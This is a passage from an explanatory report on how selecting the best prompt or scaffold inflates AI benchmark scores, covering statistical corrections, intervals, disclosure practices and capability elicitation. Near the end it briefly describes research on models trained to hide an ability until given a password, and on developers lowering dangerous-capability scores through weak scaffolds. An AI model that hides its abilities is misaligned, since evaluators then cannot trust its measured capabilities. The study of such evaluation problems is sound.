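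In most runs, the submitted scaffold's score on the held-out tasks was lower than the best score shown to the model on the second set. Ursekar and colleagues note that selection could have caused this drop, but so could a difference in difficulty between the two sets. Comparing the original scaffold's scores on both sets would help distinguish these explanations.

Many real gains remained, including on tasks from Terminal-Bench, where the original scaffold solved 24.1% of the held-out tasks. The best average result, from Claude Opus 5, closed 29% of the gap to a perfect score, which puts the improved scaffold at about 46%. Eight of the ten combinations of AI model and coding tool gained more than the benchmark's estimate of run-to-run noise. That estimate doesn't include the luck of which tasks were held out, but a gain of 22 points is hard to attribute to either kind of chance.

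These results don't contradict the average gain of zero in the July experiment. In that experiment, the original scaffold already solved between 54% and 72% of the held-out tasks, and each model had to improve its own scaffold. Ursekar and colleagues chose untuned scaffolds with obvious room for improvement, and some of the models that rewrote them were newer and stronger.

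## Correcting the winner's score without new tasks

An evaluator who has used every task to choose the variant has none left for a fresh score, but can still estimate how much luck raised the winner's score. The estimate uses a complete table of results, with one row per task, one column per variant and a 1 or 0 in each cell. Cross-fitting and the SIREN method of Zhang and colleagues also use such a table, but they split the tasks. The corrections below choose the winner on all the tasks and then adjust its score.

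### Shrinking scores towards the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse was to move every estimate towards a common average:

corrected score = average + w × (observed score − average)

w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here w is the share of a variant's lead that is real on average. It was 0.27 in the earlier example, where the spread was s = 3 points and the standard error was e = 4.9. With that w, if 20 variants average 60% and the winner scores 70.7%, the winner's corrected score is 60 + 0.27 × 10.7 = 62.9%. Shrinking doesn't change the variants' order when they all have the same standard error.

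The evaluator has to estimate s. The usual method, *empirical Bayes*, estimates s² by subtracting e² from the variance of the observed scores. In this example the observed variance averages 33, but with only 20 variants it is typically off by about 11. The estimate of s² could easily be 0 or 20 instead of 9, which would put w anywhere from 0 to 0.45. In about a fifth of such tests the estimate is zero or negative, and the correction removes the winner's entire lead.

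If the variants share questions, e² should include only the luck that differs between them. With a correlation of 0.8, that part is 4.8 of the full variance of 24, and w rises to 0.65. The observed scores then have a variance of about 14, so an evaluator who subtracted the full 24 would wrongly conclude that the variants don't differ at all.

The method also depends on how the scores are distributed. Berman and colleagues warn that it can lower the winner's score too much when one option is far better than the rest. Andrews and colleagues tested a version that assumes a bell curve. They used simulated data about economic mobility in US neighbourhoods, where the real distribution doesn't quite fit that shape. The version's intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the area.

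### Subtracting the expected maximum

If all the variants are equally good, the evaluator can subtract the expected inflation using the earlier formula, e√(1 − r) × k(N). This requires only the number of variants N, the standard error e and the correlation r. The correction is too large when the variants differ in quality, because some of the winner's lead is then real.

Ignoring the correlation can make the correction worse than useless. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* compared six ways of reporting the best prompt:

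- the uncorrected score
- a score from a simple split of the tasks
- cross-fitting
- a bootstrap
- subtracting an upper bound based on the number of prompts
- subtracting the same kind of bound based on the effective number of prompts

Subtracting the bound for the raw number of prompts overcorrected so much that the result was less accurate than the uncorrected score. The usual bound is e√(2 ln N), where e is the standard error of one prompt's score and N is the number of prompts. For 100 prompts on 100 questions at 50% accuracy, it is about 15 points, so subtracting it makes the score less accurate whenever the true inflation is below 7.5 points.

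Using the effective number gave a squared error no higher than any other method's. This is surprising, because the study's effective numbers of 1.5 to 3.5 are too small to explain the inflation it measured. Two errors may have cancelled. For 3.5 variants, the exact expected maximum is 4.7 points, but the usual bound gives 7.9, which happens to be close to the 8.8 points measured on one of the tasks. Combining such a low effective number with the exact formula would probably subtract too little.

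### The bootstrap and why it fails at ties

The *bootstrap* estimates the luck by repeating the selection on imitation tests made from the real one. With m tasks, it works as follows:

1. Draw m tasks at random from the record, with replacement, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all.
2. Score every variant on the drawn tasks and pick the winner.
3. Subtract that variant's score on the original test from its score on the drawn tasks.
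4. Repeat thousands of times, average the differences and subtract the average from the published score.

Drawing whole rows keeps every variant's result on a task together, so the correlation between variants carries over without anyone having to estimate it.

The procedure lowers the winner's score by too little when the leading variants are nearly tied. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good and one scored highest on the original test by luck. Every imitation test draws from the same tasks, so that prompt has an advantage in each one. Step 3 treats this advantage as ability and measures only the new luck from redrawing the tasks.

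For equally good variants with normal errors, the ordinary bootstrap removes an average of 1/√2, or 71%, of the inflation. In the opening example, it would subtract 6.4 of the 9.1 points. Adding tasks, even going from 100 to 10,000, doesn't increase this share, because the luck in the original scores and the luck from resampling shrink at the same rate.

The repair is to draw fewer tasks. If each imitation test has only q tasks, the new luck is larger than the original luck and mostly decides which variant wins. Multiplying the result by √(q/m) then scales it back to the size of the real test. The average share of the inflation removed becomes

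1 / √(1 + q/m)

The table applies this to the 20 equal prompts on 100 questions.

| Tasks drawn (q) | Share of inflation removed | Points left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 2.7 |
| 63 | 78% | 2.0 |
| 25 | 89% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.4 |

Very small bootstrap draws have the opposite fault of hiding real differences. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true scores of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks. The better model nearly always won, so the true inflation was only 0.008 points. The bootstrap subtracted 0.18 points when it drew 268 tasks and 0.82 points when it drew 41.

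### RULER

Xu and colleagues turned this repaired bootstrap into a standard report for leaderboards in November 2026. They call it RULER, short for Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report. In the notation used here, its correction for first place is

correction = √(q/m) × average of (winner's score on the drawn tasks − same model's score on all m tasks)

By default, q is m^0.9 rounded down, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. The same calculation gives a correction for every other place on the leaderboard. They prove that the remaining bias shrinks faster than 1/√m if the models fall into groups, with exactly equal true scores within each group and clear gaps between groups. They also tested the method on data, because real models rarely have exactly equal true scores.

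The correction was tested on 14 benchmarks by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, picking the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. The gap for each benchmark is the average difference between the winner's two scores over the 200 splits, ignoring the sign of that average. Across the 14 benchmarks, the mean gap was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points. On LiveBench's 50 instruction-following tasks, it fell from 7.8 to 3.2, and on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, the correction overshot by 1.6 points.

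They also simulated 100 leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores, and compared several corrections. The table shows the results for the winner, in percentage points.

| Correction | Average amount subtracted | Average bias left | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinkage | 0.32 | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.95 | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| RULER's bootstrap | 1.20 | 0.21 | 1.55 |
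| Repeated half-splits | 1.35 | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Shrinkage probably did so little because the 173 models varied widely in quality. This variation makes s large and makes the winner's lead look real, even though the top models are close together. Repeated half-splits removed almost all the bias, but the amount they subtracted varied more from one simulated leaderboard to the next. Even the best correction reduced the typical error by only about a fifth, because it can't remove the luck that the random choice of tasks adds to any score.

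On the real SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, two entries tie for first place at 79.2%. Because they are tied, RULER subtracts the average of its corrections for first and second place, 0.90 points, from each score, giving 78.3%. The correction for first place alone is 1.12 points when RULER draws 268 tasks at a time, the default, and 1.91 points when it draws 12. The default gave the smallest correction of the six draw sizes tried on all 14 benchmarks, so for closely matched leaders the published corrections are more likely too small than too large.

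Seven of the 13 record increases in 2025 were smaller than 0.90 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a developer needs a lead larger than the estimated inflation to claim a record with confidence. That is a sensible minimum, but it isn't sufficient. The previous record was also a winner's score, so part of the inflation cancels in the comparison. But if two entries get different results on 10% of the 500 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a one-point lead could easily be luck.

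### Intervals that allow for selection

A corrected score still needs an interval around it. Andrews and colleagues describe three kinds that account for the choice of the winner.

A *projection interval* is wide enough to cover the true scores of all the variants at once, so it covers the winner's true score whichever variant wins. For 20 independent variants and 95% confidence, it extends 3.02 standard errors on either side of the observed score, instead of 1.96.

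A *conditional interval* accounts for the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up. If the runner-up scored 67%, the winner's score must have been above 67%, so its possible values follow a bell curve with everything below 67% cut off. The interval contains every true score whose cut-off curve would make the observed score neither unusually high nor unusually low. The same calculation gives a corrected score that is equally likely to be too high or too low.

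A *hybrid interval* applies the conditional method but stays within a slightly wider projection interval.

The table shows the 95% intervals for a winner that scored 69% among 20 independent variants, with a standard error of 4.9 points.

| Interval | Runner-up at 67% | Runner-up at 59% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59% to 79% | 59% to 79% |
| Projection | 54% to 84% | 54% to 84% |
| Conditional | 24% to 78% | 58% to 79% |
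| Hybrid | 51% to 78% | 57% to 79% |

When the runner-up is two points behind, the conditional method lowers the winner's score from 69% to 62%, but its interval is almost uselessly wide. A much weaker variant that happened to win would usually score just above the cut-off too, so the data can't rule out a very low true score. When the runner-up is ten points behind, the corrected score is still 69%, and the conditional and hybrid intervals are both nearly the same as the ordinary one. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that the hybrid interval never matches the ordinary one exactly, because it reserves part of its permitted error for the projection step.

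The conditional interval is wide, but it offers a stronger guarantee than the other two. It covers the true score 95% of the time for each variant that might win, while the others reach 95% only on average over all possible winners. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid interval unless someone specifically needs the stronger guarantee.

JOBSTART was a trial of job training for American high-school dropouts at 13 sites. The San Jose site raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while the other sites had little effect. When the government copied San Jose's programme at 12 new sites, the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. Applying the conditional and hybrid corrections for the winner's curse changes the San Jose estimate by at most $3, because the site's lead was so large. The gap between the two results must therefore come from some other difference between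 San Jose and the new sites.

The corrections made more difference for neighbourhoods chosen for families with housing vouchers, based on how well poor children from each area did as adults. Averaged over 50 US regions, the ordinary estimate was that children from the chosen neighbourhoods would rank 12.3 percentile points higher in adult income than children from the areas where voucher families lived. The hybrid estimate was 10.3 points. Its interval was about three times as wide as the ordinary one, and the conditional interval was 19 times as wide.

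### Matching the method to the goal

A correction that gives the most accurate average may be a poor choice for another purpose. *Valuing Winners* (Berman and colleagues, May 2026) uses simulated experiments with two treatments to compare correction methods for different goals a decision-maker might have. The table summarises its recommendations for someone who wants to know the true value of the treatment they chose.

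| Goal | Treatments equal or nearly so | One treatment clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best treatment | Highest raw score | Highest raw score |
| Estimate its value without bias | Cross-fitting | Raw score |
| Keep the typical error small | Shrinkage or raw score | Raw score |
| Give a reliable interval | Sample splitting, hybrid or empirical likelihood | Ordinary interval |

*Empirical likelihood*, in the version that they introduce, first tests whether the leading treatments could be tied and then sets the interval's width accordingly.

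None of the corrections in the table helps an evaluator choose a better variant, and splitting the data makes the choice worse. An evaluator can therefore pick the variant with the highest raw score and use a correction only when reporting how good that variant is.

Correcting the bias can also make a decision harder, because it usually makes the estimate more variable. A company that will replace its current prompt only if a new one is clearly better may no longer be able to tell whether the new prompt is an improvement.

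These recommendations apply only loosely to benchmarks. The main simulations had 20 to 100 people in total, each assigned to one treatment, so the treatments' errors were independent. Prompts tested on the same questions have correlated errors, and an evaluator may be comparing dozens of prompts. Another simulation, based on a commercial testing platform, had two to ten treatments. Shrinkage had the smallest typical error when there were few treatments, but the bootstrap had a smaller error than shrinkage as the number of treatments grew.

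### Sets of plausible winners

An evaluator can also report every variant that might be the best. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses a method called *multiple comparisons with the best*. The method compares each model with the best of the others and drops any that trail by more than chance could explain. A bootstrap sets the threshold for all the comparisons together, so the truly best model stays in the set at least 95% of the time.

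The experimenters tried the method on data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. When they redrew the test prompts, the top-ranked model was truly the best only 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The 95% sets contained 8 to 35 models.

RULER has a similar feature that groups entries whose likely ranks overlap. By default, it uses a range containing 80% of each entry's simulated ranks, which produced the group of 13 leading entries on SWE-bench Verified mentioned earlier. With a 95% range, the group grows to 24. The two tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the imitation tests, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. Unlike the sets in *The Leaderboard Lottery*, these groups have no guaranteed probability of including the best entry.

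A third approach tests every pair of models in both directions and derives a range of possible ranks for each model. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) includes methods of this kind in its comparisons on 395 models. Comparing 20 prompts this way takes 380 tests, and each needs a stricter threshold to account for the others.

A set of prompts that could each be the best doesn't give an estimate of the winner's expected score, but it can help the evaluator choose a prompt. If the set contains eight prompts, the evaluator loses little by picking the shortest or cheapest of them.

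### Variants missing from the record

All these methods can correct only for variants whose results were kept. Suppose a developer tests 27 prompts on 100 questions, and every prompt has a true score of 60%, with independent errors. The best prompt will score 69.8% on average. Given the results for all 27 prompts, even the ordinary bootstrap would subtract about 6.9 of the 9.8 points due to luck.

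If the developer discards 26 columns and publishes only the winner's, every imitation test has only one candidate. Its score averages 69.8% across the tests, so the bootstrap subtracts nothing. Drawing fewer tasks doesn't help, and there are no other variants to shrink the score towards. A developer who tried a single prompt with a true score of 70% could publish the same column, so no one could distinguish the two cases from that column alone.

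The same limit applies to a leaderboard with many entries, because RULER corrects only for the choice among public entries. Xu and colleagues list selective reporting among the biases that their method doesn't cover. A bootstrap over public votes would also fail to account for the 27 private variants that Singh and colleagues attributed to Meta.

Even a complete record isn't enough to correct the winner's score if the developer wrote later variants in response to earlier scores. In the leaderboard attack described earlier, the final score was 20 points too high, but a correction that assumes all 101 submissions were equally good would subtract only about 12.5 points.

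If a developer discloses the number of discarded variants but not their results, a reader can still estimate the inflation under different assumptions about how correlated the variants' errors are. For 27 equally good prompts, the expected inflation is 9.8 points if the errors are independent and 4.4 points if their correlation is 0.8. Yang and Chen use this kind of reasoning to test whether hidden selection could explain a published lead. They checked their formula by replaying the selection on real models' answers. Across 96 cases, the formula never clearly understated the role of chance when they used the lowest correlation between any two models in a family, but it did so in four cases when they used the average correlation.

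## Reporting the spread of scores and the search effort

Fresh tasks and statistical corrections address only the gap between the winning variant's observed and true scores. Readers who won't use that variant need to know how the model performs with others, so an evaluator has to publish more than the maximum score.

### Range, average and quantiles

The five variants in the report's first table had observed scores of 58%, 66%, 71%, 63% and 57%. The table below summarises those scores and the variants' true scores.

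| Summary | Observed scores | True scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 71% | 66% |
| Average | 63% | 62% |
| Median | 63% | 62% |
| Range | 14 points | 9 points |
| Standard deviation | 5.8 points | 3.4 points |

The average is the safest of these because it involves no selection, so luck is as likely to lower it as to raise it. It is still imprecise. If 20 prompts share 100 questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging over the prompts reduces the standard error only from 4.9 to 4.4 points.

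Luck and additional variants both widen the range of scores. The standard deviation doesn't grow with the number of variants, but luck still inflates it, and an evaluator has to subtract the sampling variance to remove most of that effect.

The median is the score a user gets from a typical prompt, and only one prompt in 20 scores above the 95th percentile. A user who tries 13 or 14 random prompts has about an even chance of finding one above it, because the chance that none exceeds it is 0.95^13 or 0.95^14, both close to one half. But sampling noise inflates the high quantiles of observed scores. If every prompt has a true score of 60% and errors on 100 questions are independent, the 95th percentile of observed scores is 68%.

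### The expected best of n variants

A curve can show how the best score rises with the size of the search. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed one for researchers who train a model many times with different settings and keep the best. It needs only the scores that the search has already produced. With B scores sorted from lowest (v₁) to highest (v_B), the estimate is

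expected best of n = Σ vⱼ × [(j/B)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/B)ⁿ]

The fraction j/B is the share of scores no higher than vⱼ, so (j/B)ⁿ is the chance that n random draws all fall at or below vⱼ. Subtracting the same chance for the next lower score gives the probability that vⱼ is the maximum. For n = 2, the five scores above get weights of 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the expected best is 65.9%.

This formula can draw the same score twice, which makes the estimate too low on average. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved this and gave an unbiased alternative, which averages the maximum over every possible set of n different scores:

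expected best of n = Σ vⱼ × C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The table applies both formulas to the five observed scores. The last column uses the same sets of variants but gives the average true score of the variant with the highest observed score in each set.

| Variants tried (n) | Dodge's formula | Tang's formula | Winner's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
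| 1 | 63.0% | 63.0% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 65.9% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| 3 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 63.6% |
| 4 | 68.4% | 70.0% | 63.6% |
| 5 | 69.1% | 71.0% | 64.0% |

Tang's curve rises by eight points, but someone who ran the search would gain only two. The formula gives an unbiased estimate of the best *observed* score, so a curve built from selection-set scores is as inflated as the maximum. With the 20 equally good prompts from the opening example, the curve would rise from 60% to about 69% even though the search would find no better prompt.

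An evaluator with a complete table of results can draw a less biased curve without running the model again. For each set of n variants, the evaluator finds the variant that scores best on half of the tasks and records its score on the other half. The average of these held-out scores estimates the last column for a search that selects on half as many tasks.

Both formulas also assume that the variants are independent random draws. If an evaluator wrote the twentieth prompt after reading the failures of the first nineteen, a random five of the twenty don't represent what a search that stopped at five would have found.

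Even with these limits, the curve can show that which method scores higher depends on the search effort. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each of two text classifiers. Logistic regression, the simpler method, had the higher expected score in searches of fewer than ten settings, and a neural network had the higher expected score in larger searches. A table of best scores would have shown only the network's lead, 40.5% to 39.8%.

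Such crossings can be due to chance. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 trials from the same search data, and one network overtook another in only one of them. An ordinary bootstrap measures this uncertainty poorly. In Tang and colleagues' simulations with 50 scores, its 95% intervals contained the true expected best of 20 only about 70% of the time. Lourie and colleagues constructed bands that contain the whole curve with the stated probability. These bands account for chance in which settings the search tried, but they don't remove the inflation from scoring the winner on the same data used to select it.

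### Scoring a model over many prompts

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argued that evaluators should choose the summary to suit the reader. They proposed four numbers, calculated over many paraphrases of one instruction:

- The *maximum* is for a developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product.
- The *average* is for a company that wants to show how its model copes with different wordings.
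- *Saturation* is 1 − (maximum − average), and is high when an ordinary prompt does almost as well as the best.
- The *combined score* is saturation × maximum, for a service such as a chatbot that needs both.

Reporting the maximum score instead of the average can make a large difference. On a task that asked for rhyming words, two models tied for first place with a maximum of 74%, but their averages were 17% and 15%.

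For the five variants in the table, the maximum is 0.71, saturation is 0.92 and the combined score is 0.65. Using the average true score and variant C's true score instead gives a combined score of 0.63. Luck inflates the combined score less than the maximum because it also lowers saturation, but a reader who sees only the combined score can't separate the two effects.

Mizrahi and colleagues tested each paraphrase on 100 examples, with about 240 paraphrases per task on one benchmark. If 200 paraphrases were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be 13.5 points too high. The researchers advise developers to check the chosen prompt on new examples.

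Running hundreds of prompts on a full benchmark is expensive. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed PromptEval to estimate the whole distribution from a small part of the table of results:

1. The program spreads a limited number of runs evenly, so that each prompt template answers about as many questions as any other, and each question goes to about as many templates.
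2. It fits a quality θᵢ for each template and a difficulty βⱼ for each question, using the formula below.
3. It fills in the missing results with the fitted probabilities and averages them with the recorded ones to estimate each template's score.
4. It sorts the estimated scores and reads off the quantiles.

The formula comes from educational testing, where it predicts whether a given student will answer a given question correctly:

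P(template i gets question j right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

A template with quality 0.5 has an 82% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −1 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 1.5. The template doesn't need to answer every question, because other templates' results show which questions are hard.

Polo and colleagues report that they can accurately estimate score quantiles across 100 templates on MMLU with as many evaluations as it takes to run two templates in full, or 2% of the complete table. They interpret the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve and the 5th as what a user who knows little about prompting would experience. Those interpretations are plausible, but the quantiles describe the pool of templates, and real users may write very different prompts.

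The formula also assumes that a better template improves the odds on every question. It can't represent two templates that suit different questions, even though rewording a prompt often changes which questions a model gets right. The method estimates each template's score on the benchmark's own questions, so even with perfect estimates, the top quantiles would still partly reflect which questions the benchmark happened to include.

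### Fixed scaffolds and full grids in 2026

Recent evaluations often just report each variant's score or the range of scores. Ku reported the score under each of three prompts, and Romanou and colleagues reported the gap between the best and worst wording. Starace reported the accuracy of all 15 combinations of model and scaffold with 95% intervals, and ranked the combinations by cost per correct answer.

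Several evaluators of agents use the same scaffold for every model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper from May 2026, cites as examples the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the standard scaffold for SWE-bench Pro, and the research group Epoch AI's recommendation to use mini-SWE-agent when comparing models. A fixed scaffold prevents a developer from choosing the best of many scaffolds, but it may suit some models better than others.

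The position paper accepts two designs as valid. One uses a fixed scaffold, and the other runs every model in every scaffold, with at least two of each. The paper demonstrates the second design on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per combination. It uses a minimal scaffold without retries or checks and a full scaffold with both.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
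|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model ranked first once. With 100 tasks, the gaps between models could be luck, but every model improved at each step from the minimal scaffold to the full one, gaining 8.5 to 13 points in total. The paper reports that the scaffold accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model. That ratio depends heavily on the design, because the experimenters chose models with similar coding scores and deliberately different scaffolds. In Dan and colleagues' larger grid, the model explained more of the variance than the scaffold did.

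The position paper also asks every developer who submits an agent result to attach a "Harness Card". The card describes the scaffold in seven parts: where the agent runs, its tools, how it handles context, its control loop, what it logs, how it checks its work and what it may do. These details help others reproduce a score and see why two scores differ. But they describe the scaffold that produced the published result, not how many scaffolds the developer tried. The paper acknowledges that disclosure alone may not stop developers from picking a scaffold to suit their claims.

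### What a reader needs to know about the search

To judge a best-of score, a reader needs to know how the developer found it.

| Detail | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| Variants tried, including abandoned ones | How many chances luck had |
| Tasks used for choosing and for scoring | How large the luck was, and whether the score is held-out |
| Cost in answers, money and working time | Whether a user could afford the same search |
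| Stopping rule | Whether the search ended because a score looked good |
| Who chose, and what they had seen | Whether earlier results shaped later variants, and whether the chooser had an interest in the outcome |
| Discarded variants' results on each task | Everything needed for a correction or an expected-best curve |

A complete disclosure can be short. An evaluator might report that 20 prompts, all written before the first run, averaged 60% on the same 100 questions, and that the best scored 67% on those questions and then 62% on 400 new ones. The evaluator would add that the work took 2,400 answers and two days, and publish the table of results.

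If the developer can report only one item, the results of the discarded variants are the most useful, because readers can count the variants and estimate the correlation between their scores from them. A count alone can mislead, as the leaderboard attack described earlier shows.

Registering the plan before testing makes the count and the stopping rule easier to check. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations. Starace's registered plan called for reasoning mode to be on and every scaffold to have the same tools, but the study left reasoning off and gave one scaffold different tools. Starace lists both changes, and readers can compare them with the original plan.

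### What papers disclose

Few papers describe the search in this much detail. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% reported the limits of the search.

Research on prompting has a similar gap. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed software-engineering papers and found that 70% printed the prompt word for word, 44% gave results for different prompts, and only 46.5% mentioned any tuning. The survey counted 24 reports of the number of prompt iterations. Its percentages imply about 143 papers, so at most about 17% gave that number. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) surveyed 23 papers on language models and data visualisation and found that 12 omitted their prompts.

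The largest audit, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), used a language model to extract details from the full text of about 4,760 papers that evaluated AI models in medicine, law, education and other fields. A prompting strategy was reported in 71.9% of the papers, but only 21.2% of those testing a model with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on. Of the papers testing models that could use tools, 5.6% reported whether the models had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) reported every setting that applied. Among papers from 2026, the share was 3%.

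Some of these omissions may be harmless, since a researcher who gave a model no tools may not have thought to say so. The audit recorded the settings behind each result but not how many others the researchers had tried, so even the 36 complete papers may not have disclosed their search effort.

Reports from AI developers have a similar problem. Mizrahi and colleagues noted that the papers introducing LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini did not give the instruction templates behind their benchmark scores. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes that developers report each score with its metric and prompting configuration, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities. But a prompting configuration describes only the selected variant, not the others that were tried. On Arena, developers don't have to disclose how many private variants they tested.

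### The case for tuned prompts

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* that evaluators should tune the prompt for each model instead of giving every model the same plain prompt. Companies usually tune the prompt for the model they intend to use, so a test with one static prompt measures a product that nobody would deploy. In their experiments on public and internal industry benchmarks, tuning the prompt for each model greatly changed the final ranking.

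Their argument is strong for a company choosing a model. If model A scores 70% with the shared prompt and 72% after tuning, while model B goes from 65% to 80%, the company should choose B, provided the gains are real. The average over many paraphrases would be a poor guide too, because it includes prompts the company would discard after a few tries. The average also depends on who wrote the paraphrases, since adding ten broken prompts lowers it without changing what the model can do.

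Tuning every model is fair only if each gets a similar amount of search. The final scores should come from tasks that weren't used in the search. The search effort should also be similar to the reader's own. A company that will try five prompts learns more from the expected score of the best of five, calculated with held-out scores, than from the result of a search over 500.

Someone who types questions into a chatbot doesn't tune the prompt, so the median or 5th-percentile score across ordinary wordings forecasts their results better than the tuned score does. An evaluator who has already run the search can publish both the typical and the tuned score with almost no extra work.

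### Looking for the ceiling

Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities have another reason to search hard, because they want to know the most a model can do. A low score may only mean that they didn't search hard enough. The AI Security Institute presents careful elicitation as a way to avoid underestimating what models can do.

METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published example guidelines with the same purpose. The score should represent what the model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement after training, such as better prompts or fine-tuning. Evaluators search intensively for better prompts and scaffolds on a development set. In METR's accompanying protocol, they then run the result on held-out test tasks, with a set token budget for each task.

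Both the spread of scores and the search effort need to be reported because the best observed score can overstate the winning variant's true score while understating what the model can do. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 50 hacking tasks, each prompt has a true score of 30%, and the errors are independent. The best score will average about 42%. Suppose also that the model would reach 70% with a scaffold nobody tried, one with better tools. The 42% is then 12 points above the true score of every prompt tried and 28 points below what the model could score with that scaffold.

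These errors don't reliably cancel. Trying more rewordings of the prompt would raise the observed score without finding the better scaffold. If a company had decided to add safeguards at 40%, the lucky score would lead to the right decision in this case, but the same score would lead to the same decision for a model whose true ceiling was 30%.

The ceiling is at least as high as any variant's true score, so the lower end of the winner's held-out confidence interval is also a lower limit for the ceiling, at the same confidence level. The raw maximum does not provide such a limit. According to Starace, METR treats its published estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete as reasonable lower bounds. Its researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others, so these bounds may be closer to the ceiling for some models than for others.

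Nobody has a comparable method for finding an upper limit. Neither formula can produce a value above the highest score already observed, so an expected-best curve that levels off does not establish one. Dodge and colleagues make no claim about larger searches. A flat curve for 50 rewordings also gives no evidence about what a new tool would add. Starace cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

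Evaluators can add a safety margin to the measured score to allow for improvements from further elicitation. METR has published research on how large this margin should be, and its *autonomy evals guide* calls its estimates of those improved scores very approximate. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes drawn out hidden abilities long after a model's release. It tests elicitation methods on models trained to hide an ability until given a password. Researchers can then check whether a method reveals an ability they know is there, which is impossible with an ordinary model.

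Evaluators should add any margin for future improvements to the held-out score. The lucky 42% already includes 12 points that have nothing to do with future improvements, and this excess would be different for an evaluator who used a different number of prompts or tasks.

### Searching for a low score

A developer can also benefit from a low score, for instance if a high one would delay a release or require costly safeguards, and selecting among prompts can bias the score downward just as much as upward. In the opening example, the worst of the 20 prompts would average about 51%, nine points below the true score. If the rules required safeguards at 55%, one prompt chosen in advance would score below that threshold about one time in seven, while the lowest of 20 would do so more than nine times in ten.

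Retesting on new tasks would reveal this kind of selection, because the score would return to about 60%, but it would not reveal that a scaffold really is weak. For example, a developer who published only o4-mini's 6% from Kapoor and colleagues' generalist scaffold could repeat the test on new tasks and get a similar result.

The developer can get a low score without searching for the worst variant. Leaving out a tool, setting a tight token limit or stopping after the first few prompts can keep a score low, and each may look like an ordinary way to save money. Testing many variants doesn't prevent this if all of them are rewordings inside the same weak scaffold. To judge a reassuring safety result, readers therefore need to know which tools and methods the developer tried, as well as how many variants.

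An outside evaluator with enough access to the model can run a separate search to test whether the developer's figure is below the model's ceiling. One variant with a clearly higher held-out score is enough to show that it is. If the outside search finds nothing better, the figure becomes more credible, but only to the extent that this search covered approaches the developer's search didn't.
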